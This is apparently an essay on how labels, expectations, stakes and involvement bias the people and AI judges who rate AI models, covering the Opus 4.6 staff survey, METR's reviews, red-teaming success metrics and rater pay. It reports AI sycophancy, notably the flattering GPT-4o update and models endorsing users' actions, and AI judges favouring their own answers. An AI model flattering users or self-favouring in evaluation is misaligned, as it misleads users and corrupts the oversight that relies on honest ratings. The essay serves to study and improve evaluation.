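A direct test of whether models' names affect ratings would show people the same answers with the names swapped, so that Claude's answer is labelled "GPT" and GPT's is labelled "Claude". Such experiments on people appear to be very rare. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) left model names out of its tests on people on the ground that humans "are not likely to be impacted" by them. Public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, can't replace these experiments because the site reveals the names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains.

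A few experiments have given chatbots invented names. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Half read that the chatbot was called DiscoveryAI and came from an American company, and the rest read that it was called ZhengheAI and came from a Chinese one. Both groups were in fact debating GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the participant's opinion.

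The chatbot changed people's minds substantially, and by about the same amount under either name. Participants did not argue back more or concede less to the "Chinese" model. Liu and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect big enough to matter, and the results mostly supported the conclusion that the name had no such effect. The only reliable difference came before the debate, when participants rated the "Chinese" model lower on goodwill and integrity but not on competence.

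*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar split. Warning banners changed what people thought of a chatbot but not how far it swayed them. The 2,610 participants used a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. The banners differed between groups, and one warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong.

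These results are less reassuring about names than they first appear, because the labels did change people's opinions, and a rater's job is to report an opinion of an answer. A rater could be persuaded by an argument from a model they distrust and still mark it down. Neither experiment settles whether this happens, because neither asked people to grade identical answers under different names.

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 173 people in the UK a choice between two versions of a fictional model, one with five stars for performance and a poor energy grade, and the other with three stars and a good energy grade. Both versions used GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who picked the three-star version were less satisfied with it (a median score of 5.33, against 6.00 for the other version) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33).

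Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect because the participants expected less and reported less. This is plausible, but the participants chose their own version, and people who give up two stars to save energy may judge technology differently from the rest. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so they read different answers. Assigning the versions at random would have removed the first problem.

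Invented names also lack the reputations of real models. Someone who has relied on one company's model for a year has firm expectations of its answers, which a one-paragraph description of "ZhengheAI" can't reproduce. The effect of real names on human raters could therefore be larger than these experiments suggest, or negligible among raters who have no opinion of the companies.

### AI judges

Researchers have tested the effect of swapping names more often on AI judges than on human raters. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models judge 30 blog posts labelled with the true author's name, a false name or no name. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who had written the post. The names shifted votes for the best post by up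 to 50 percentage points, but ratings of specific qualities by no more than 12.

A label can shift ratings even if it doesn't name a model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. They scored a set 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model", regardless of which was true. Attributing text to a human can also change ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models agreed less with the same statements after reading that "a person from China" had written them. The drop was largest for DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese.

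Hiding names does not make an AI judge neutral, however. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank their own and one another's answers to doctors' questions, with the names hidden. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Revealing the names reduced this bias by about 0.09 positions, so something in the answers must have produced most of it.

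None of this shows how people behave, and the two experiments that tested both people and AI judges gave opposite results. In the experiment on Queneau's styles, labels affected the AI judges two and a half times as much as they affected people. In the fallacy experiment, labels hardly changed the AI judges' ratings but changed people's a great deal. An evaluator therefore can't assume that labels will affect human raters in the same way as AI judges.

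### Seeing the AI's answer first

Seeing an AI's verdict before reaching their own could also expose raters to two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied both as problems for scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

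Recchia and colleagues reanalysed transcripts from an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues let people talk to a language model while answering difficult questions. The pairs had done better than either the people or the model alone, which seemed to show that people can question a model and catch its mistakes. The reanalysis found that on a test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and that they did best when they sent none.

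This pattern suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. That way, a person and a model can score higher together than either would alone, even if neither detects an error. The strategy stops working as supervision once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The evidence that people used it is indirect, because harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. A second test in the same data, on long stories that participants had no time to read in full, did not show this pattern.

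In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and estimated once more. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4, but these did not improve their accuracy overall.

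GPT-4 answered 12 of the 48 questions incorrectly. On those, participants moved towards its answer when they read it, and became even more confident in it after their research. Many reasoned that if they had found nothing to contradict the AI, it was probably right. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research did help a little, in that participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

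Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias. They may be right, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. No group researched the questions without seeing the answer first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error came from seeing it and how much from the difficulty of the subjects. Some deference was also sensible, because the model was right three times out of four.

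The whole procedure raised participants' accuracy from little better than guessing to about 74%, with some 20 minutes of work on each question. GPT-4 alone scored 75%, so participants would have been about as accurate if they had accepted everything the model wrote.

The same trade-off would arise if a labelling tool suggested "harmful" or "acceptable" before the rater had read the transcript. Mostly correct suggestions would probably make an inexpert rater more accurate on average. But the rater's remaining mistakes would tend to match the tool's, which is a serious problem when the human label is meant to check the tool. If the people who found cheating by hand for AISI had seen its monitor's verdicts first, they might have missed the same cases the monitor missed, making it look better than it was.

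It is hard to predict from the freelancers how strong this effect would be. They could look up the correct answers to their questions, whereas a safety rater often has only a policy to consult and may feel freer to disagree with the suggestion, or less sure of their grounds for disagreeing. An evaluator could measure the effect by showing the suggestion to a random half of its raters and comparing their labels with those of the other half.

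### Knowing the hypothesis

Raters may also know what the researchers hope to find, but in 2019 the political scientists Mummolo and Peterson reported that survey participants barely changed their answers when they knew the hypothesis. This makes it less likely that participants in the Japanese disclosure experiment were simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They rated each author before and after learning about the AI, so they could easily have guessed that the researchers expected a drop.

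Some kinds of unblinding may do more harm than others. A contractor who has heard that the new model should refuse more often, but who cannot tell which model wrote a reply, has no way to favour it. A contractor who also knows the source can lean towards the hypothesis in doubtful cases. Even then, Mummolo and Peterson's result suggests that many people won't lean far just to please a researcher. But their participants had little reason to care whether the hypothesis was true, unlike a safety team that has spent months on the new model.

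## Do raters with a stake in the result score differently?

Unlike the participants in Mummolo and Peterson's study, an expert witness has a client who wants a particular answer. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to score the offenders as more dangerous. The evidence on people who rate AI is much less direct, and the best-documented case is a survey Anthropic ran among its own staff.

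### One set of files, two employers

Many US states can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if a court decides that they are still dangerous, and the courts rely on experts' risk scores. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) point out in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* that experts for the state have reported much higher scores in such cases than experts for the defence. Bias could explain the gap, but so could the way lawyers choose experts. Lawyers look for experts whose opinions they expect to like, so a strict expert may work mostly for prosecutors without ever changing a score to help them. Murrie's team ruled out this second explanation by assigning experts to sides at random, which gave each side about the same mix of strict and lenient experts.

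The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the researchers deceived the experts. They attracted experienced practitioners by offering two days of free training. A few weeks later, the experts returned for what they believed was a large official consultation. Each met a supposed attorney for their side, who made slightly slanted remarks (for the defence, that not every sex offender is likely to reoffend) and hinted at more paid work. Each expert then scored four real cases for $400. Four participants became suspicious, and the researchers discarded their data, according to the blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013).

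The experts used two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires judgements of character, such as whether an offender is "glib". The Static-99R relies mostly on facts in the record, such as earlier convictions. According to an article from Palo Alto University, the side the experts were assigned to affected PCL-R scores more than Static-99R scores. On the Static-99R, the difference between the sides was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

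The largest difference between prosecution and defence experts was 0.85 standard deviations. At that difference, if scores follow a bell curve, about 80% of the prosecution's experts would score the same file higher than the average defence expert would. The average bias in medical trials that used measurement scales was 0.23 standard deviations, but 0.85 is a maximum, so we can't conclude from these figures that forensic experts are more biased than doctors.

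It is harder to tell which part of the arrangement affected the scores. The experts' fee did not depend on their scores, but the hint of future work, the attorney's remarks, or simply a sense of being on a team may have influenced them. The researchers also had no neutral group, so the prosecution's experts may have scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. An AI developer's employee is in a similar position, since their salary doesn't depend on any one label but their employer and colleagues hope for a certain result.

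A structured instrument seems to leave less room for bias in the score, but an expert must still decide how to present that score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting Static-99R results that convey the lowest possible risk. Nobody assigned these evaluators to their usual side, so the difference may partly reflect whom lawyers choose to hire.

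### Sponsored drug studies

Drug research has a similar pattern, though the evidence that funding causes it is weaker. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies of such products. The manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often.

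This is an association, and sponsorship may not have caused all of it. Companies may mainly fund trials of products that already look promising. They may also compare their drug with a weak alternative, which would produce a favourable result even if assessors judged every patient correctly. Poor blinding doesn't explain the pattern, because the sponsored studies reported adequate blinding more often than the others.

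Lundh and colleagues also found that a study's conclusions agreed with its results less often when the study was sponsored. This is closer to rating bias, because it concerns how people described results they already had.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. That ability would have brought further safety obligations. The model had already passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none believed the model could be made to replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

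At first, eleven called this unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had not called it unlikely. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, for instance that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been judging a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

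The outside evaluator METR examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the AI Safety Level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to that decision. The crucial question was in a table whose heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Respondents therefore knew what depended on their answers and could see which answer the company expected. METR thought the wording could nudge people towards understating the model's capabilities, though it did not object to stating the survey's purpose.

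The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even if every employee chose it, the result would not rule out a substantial risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

METR objected that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than in a survey. But contacting only the people who gave one answer can skew a count even without pressure. Suppose that 13 of 16 employees think a replacement unlikely and three think it likely. Two of the 13 misread the question and tick "likely", and one of the three ticks "unlikely" by mistake, so the first count shows four who think it likely. If the company talks only to those four, it will correct two mistakes and miss the third. The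 final count will be two instead of three, even though everyone was honest and both corrections were right. Talking to all 16 would have caught mistakes in both directions.

Anthropic also wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no" in the published result. It told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review, but removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

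### How much the survey's flaws mattered

METR rated the title, the heading, the selective follow-up and the small sample as minor issues, and the coarse answer options as more serious. It also doubted whether staff can accurately judge AI's effect on their work at all, because of its own research on software developers. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Overestimating the benefit in this way would make a model look more capable, which would at least partly offset any tendency to understate its capability.

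In Anthropic's defence, METR saw no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it received only summaries of them. METR also agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

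Staff can judge whether a model could take over a job at Anthropic more easily than outsiders can, because they know what the job involves from week to week. Anthropic also tried to avoid one kind of skew by including people in infrastructure and general research, since the heaviest users' work may be unusually easy to automate.

The answers mattered less than the survey's opening line suggested. Anthropic had already decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. It set no pass mark for the survey, but expected a model past the threshold to get many "yes" answers across most or all of the company's research areas. Five "yes" answers out of 16 might well have led to the same decision. But the follow-up changed the published figure from five to zero, which matters to an outside reader trying to judge how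 close the model was to the threshold.

### What Anthropic relied on next

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview and published their answers without following up to clarify them. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6. Publishing the answers unchanged was better practice. The drop for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence for Anthropic's suspicion, though, because that dialogue included only people who had answered "yes" and so could not have raised the count.

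By then, staff's daily use of the model had replaced the survey as the main basis for Anthropic's decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer formed a qualitative judgement after talking with employees and observing their research. Anthropic acknowledged that it is difficult to show outsiders the basis for such a judgement.

Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user twice asked the model to check the facts in a tutorial and still found errors. Because Anthropic found these examples by searching internal reports of problems, they show that the model makes such mistakes but not how often. Similarly, the ape researchers' lists of impressive signs could not show how often an ape signed nonsense.

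Anthropic's later system cards rely more on measurement, and the threshold now includes AI doubling the pace of the company's progress. In September's card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI, and that outside testing was consistent with its conclusion. But outside testing can depend on the same insiders. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, also in September, it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

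*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

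In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But a private version of that report called a speed-up of more than two "plausible", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

Deciding whether 1.97 means "not yet two" or "about two" takes judgement, and Anthropic, which made the decision, would also face the consequences of crossing the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. An honest analyst could defend either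 answer. Replacing survey opinions with measurements has moved the room for bias from the respondents to the people who choose and interpret the measures.

### Contract raters

Contract raters usually have no stake in which model wins, but they do have one in their pay and in getting more work. In its system cards, Anthropic commits to using only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working practices. It leaves the details to its contracts with them, so the public can't tell from the cards whether raters have speed targets or bonuses.

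Journalists have described such pressures at other companies. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that contractors checking answers from Google's chatbot had deadlines as short as three minutes. In 2025 The Guardian reported that raters working on Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic had their time for some tasks cut from 30 minutes to 15. Wired reported the same month that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI, and that internal documents suggested it was using raters' work to train an automated replacement. These accounts come largely from workers and leaked documents, and they don't measure how the pressure affected the labels.

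Hurried raters make more random errors, but they may also take shortcuts that favour one model, even if they don't care which model wins. A rater with three minutes might mark a reply "acceptable" because its first line is a refusal, which would inflate the score of a model that tends to refuse and then help anyway. A hurried rater may also prefer a fluent, confident answer to one whose accuracy takes ten minutes to check.

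Raters can also save time by having an AI model do the work. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the online workers they had hired to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. If safety raters do the same, a developer that pays for human judgement may get a model's judgement instead, perhaps even that of the model under test.

Higher pay may not solve this. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that paying online workers more per task made them do more tasks but did not improve their work. How pay is determined seems to matter more. In 2011 Shaw, Horton and Chen tested 14 incentive schemes on about 2,000 online workers who answered questions about a website. Most schemes made little difference, but workers were more accurate when their pay depended on how their answers compared with other people's.

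Those questions had correct answers. But when raters hold different standards, the same scheme rewards them for guessing what the majority will say. A nurse who thinks a reply about painkillers is acceptable may learn to mark it "harmful" because most other raters do. If the platform instead checks raters against answers written by the developer, it pays them to adopt the view of a company with a stake in the result, even if they have none themselves. Fear of losing work could have a similar effect, since raters who depend on the next contract may avoid disputing the guidelines.

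### Why sincerity is no defence

Some raters distort labels on purpose. For example, a contractor clicks "acceptable" without reading the reply, or an employee recognises a violation and passes it anyway. Honest raters won't do this, and audits and penalties can deter others.

Other raters lean towards one answer without noticing. Someone who hopes a new model is safe reads a borderline transcript, sees an innocent interpretation, and moves on. When they read an equally borderline transcript from the old model, they have no such hope and keep looking until they find the problem. They never record anything they believe is false, and they cannot detect the difference by examining their own reasoning, because they don't know which label they would have chosen without the hope.

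Murrie thinks most forensic experts try to be objective. Not every expert in the experiment showed bias, but Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that as a group they were "less objective than they thought". We can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect was deliberate and how much was unintentional. The larger effect on the PCL-R is consistent with both, because a subjective instrument leaves more room for unintentional bias and also makes dishonest scores harder to detect.

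Warning people about bias may not make them better at recognising their own. In a 2002 study by Pronin, Lin and Ross, students compared themselves with their peers on good and bad qualities, then read that people tend to flatter themselves when they do this. Most of those who had rated themselves above average still said their ratings were accurate, or even too modest. If METR had asked the 16 Anthropic employees whether the survey's wording had swayed them, a sincere "no" would have been very weak evidence that it hadn't.

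## What happens when people rate interactions they took part in?

People who took part in a conversation may judge it differently than a stranger would, even if they gain nothing from a particular score. The clearest evidence comes from three experiments with 2,405 people, who rated advice about personal disputes higher when it took their side. There is less evidence about red-teamers who score their own attacks, or about researchers who grade an AI system's attempt at a question they have already answered. Both groups may be biased, but the main studies don't show in which direction.

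### Red-teamers who score their own attacks

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attacks. After each conversation, the attacker rated their own success from 0 to 4. Ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and attackers reported success about 35% of the time.

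The workers had little financial reason to exaggerate, since most earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations. None knew which of several models they were attacking. But someone who has spent four turns on a trick may want to believe it worked, and so count a vague reply as a success. The bias could also go the other way. An attacker who hoped for a complete recipe may count a partial one as a failure, though it would alarm anyone else.

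To check the attackers' ratings, Anthropic had three other people score each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's ratings.

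The kappa of 0.32 mainly shows that people disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Kappa measures how far raters agree, not who gave the higher scores, so it isn't evidence that attackers overrate their own success. Attackers who were too harsh on themselves could produce the same value. Comparing the attackers' average score with the reviewers' average on the same transcripts would show which group scored the attacks higher.

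The rise from 0.49 to 0.55 suggests that attackers saw their conversations a little differently from the reviewers. Taking part may be the reason, but the groups also differed in other ways. The reviewers all came from the freelance platform Upwork, while 307 of the 324 attackers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The reviewers also shared a chat channel where they could ask questions and discuss examples, which may partly explain why they agreed with one another.

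The exercise also produced a second measure of success. At each turn the attacker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model that scored how harmless a reply was. By that score, the models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The score was not an independent check on those ratings, because the reward model had learned from attackers' choices and Anthropic had trained the models with human feedback to get high scores from it.

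### Who decides whether an attack worked

In more recent research, software usually judges whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers found in a June 2025 search. Of these, 39 used a classifier (a program trained to recognise harmful text), 35 used an AI judge, and 14 searched for phrases typical of a refusal. Only 13 used human raters, often alongside one of the other methods. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

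Having software judge attacks avoids bias from the attacker's pride, but the choice of software can change the result. Wan and colleagues had eight automated evaluators judge the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one kind of attack. The attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One evaluator found Llama 3 significantly more vulnerable than Llama 2, mostly because it had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Another evaluator's results leaned the other way. Human labels showed little difference between the models (5.0% against 4.2%), but they all came from Wan, who applied a guideline written after a trial round of labelling.

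A single success score can combine whether the model did what the request asked with whether its output could cause harm. Wan and colleagues separate the two. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which more or less complied with the request but which nobody would have believed. An attacker is well placed to judge compliance because they know what they wanted, but they may lack the knowledge to judge harm. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to assess a reply about making methamphetamine, and an outside reviewer without training in chemistry would do no better.

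Automated judging doesn't fully remove self-involvement, because researchers who invent an attack often also decide how to count its successes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examined a study that compared its authors' own attack with a rival method. The new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the rival on 31%. But the new attack generated 392 replies to each request and counted as a success if the most promising one was harmful, while the rival had one reply per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

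To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study 50 times each, with no attack and with the replies set to vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in that study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

Some of those requests were also harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and a helpful answer would have raised the success rate. Blind raters would not have solved either problem. Even if they had labelled every reply correctly, the comparison would have been unfair because of how the researchers chose the requests and counted the tries. Nothing suggests that the attack's inventors meant to mislead anyone, and they described their procedure clearly enough for others to spot the difference.

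### Users who rate advice about themselves

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to miss a friend's wedding often hopes to hear that they were. A reply that agrees will seem perceptive, and one that disagrees will seem to overlook something. The user can't easily tell which is better, because the chatbot has heard only their account and the friend isn't there to correct it. Any harm, such as losing the friend, also comes too late to affect the rating.

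Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery by an AI model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments on how sycophantic replies affect the people who receive them.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their imagined actions. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or not to.

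| Effect of an endorsing reply, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants preferred the replies that made them more certain of themselves and less willing to make amends. They often described the endorsing replies as "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

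The verdict of the Reddit readers provided an outside standard for the imagined disputes, and participants gave higher ratings to the replies that contradicted it. The forum's readers have their own norms, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline for how often models endorse people. Nobody had heard the other side of the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the endorsing chatbot gave them the better advice. The third experiment therefore shows that agreement raises ratings, but not that the higher-rated advice was always worse.

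The experiments also did not include a neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read neutrality as approval. The gap in ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a taste for flattery. The distinction matters little to a developer who trains a model on such ratings, since the model would learn to agree either way.

How much of the preference comes from personal involvement is less clear, because the experiments compared two kinds of reply rather than two kinds of rater. People discussing their own conflicts showed no stronger preference than people who only imagined one, although the disputes and the format also differed. Strangers to the dispute might also prefer the kinder reply, and having them rate the same conversations would show how much involvement adds.

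Hiding the source of the reply would not solve the problem, because users in such cases are swayed by their own part in the dispute, which organisers cannot hide from them. In the second experiment, half of the participants read that a person had written the reply, and half that an AI system had. Participants rated the supposedly human reply 0.64 points higher in quality, but an endorsing reply affected their view of the dispute about equally in both groups.

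### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI had started to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this signal weakened the influence of other reward models. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

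Before the model's release, a small number of ordinary users received it in an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different people, and they seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says it had to choose between the positive test results and the testers' subjective impressions, and that it decided to launch. It later described this decision as "the wrong call" (FXStreet, 2025). The blogger Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

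Both groups were judging conversations they had taken part in, so involvement alone can't explain why they disagreed. But the users wanted help, while the testers were looking for faults. One might expect the company's own testers to favour a launch, which makes their doubts more credible.

But the testers did not identify the sycophancy. OpenAI had not asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release checks also had no test for sycophancy, and it began to add one afterwards. The episode is well known because the launch went badly, so to decide how much weight testers' impressions deserve, OpenAI would also need to know how often testers have had doubts about models that turned out to be fine.

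### Researchers who grade AI work on their own question

Experts can be involved in what they rate without having written any of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage to do the research and write its own paper. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as if for the conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

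These reviewers weren't blinded. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, they had chosen the questions, and they were co-authors of the study that reported their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might prefer their own approach to the agent's. Researchers who have spent months on a problem may also not want to find that a machine solved it in six days. One reviewer wrote that the AI paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The reviewer marked this as a comment to leave out of a real review, but it shows that they were comparing the AI paper with their own, a standard that ordinary conference submissions don't have to meet.

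Involvement could also have made the reviewers more generous. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, and people tend to find their own ideas reasonable. Both authors praised the agents' literature reviews, and each paper contained minor findings that interested them.

Other evidence suggests that bias did not decide the outcome. The agents had to submit their drafts to an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. But the AI reviewer usually chose "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than either author's, so the authors' involvement may have lowered the scores somewhat.

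The AI reviewer is only a weak check, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognised their faults or would have rejected any paper. A different AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

Expectations may have influenced the team's explanation of the failures more than the scores. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Before the experiments, 7 of 12 collaborators predicted that if the agents failed, the main cause would be a lack of creativity and judgement. After reading the logs, the team named poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving among five causes. The prediction may have been right, but the team concedes that it may have noticed the failures it expected more readily than others. Some co-authors preferred a different explanation,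 such as faulty reasoning. Nine of 11 collaborators had also expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug.

There are also good reasons to use involved experts. One of the agents claimed that its detector outperformed established methods. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same problem, recognised that the detector closely matched earlier published work, and knew from experience that the agent's negative results were correct. A reviewer with only a few hours might have missed both points. Blind peer review also has problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The researchers have released both reviews and invited other experts to judge the AI papers, although they withheld one paper because the human work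 it parallels was still unpublished.

### Questions for participants and for outsiders

Participants know things that a transcript may not show. Suppose a red-teamer asks for a short story about a chemist's working day. The reply may look like ordinary fiction to an outsider, but the red-teamer knows that it contains the step they were missing. Likewise, a user knows whether the suggested code ran on their computer.

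Distance from a subject can reduce a rater's understanding as well as their bias. In the Google DeepMind study *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), red-teamers tried to make a model produce hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups, and other people rated the conversations. Raters who belonged to the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the difference (44% against 41%) could have been due to chance. Raters from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. None of the raters had taken part in the conversations they rated.

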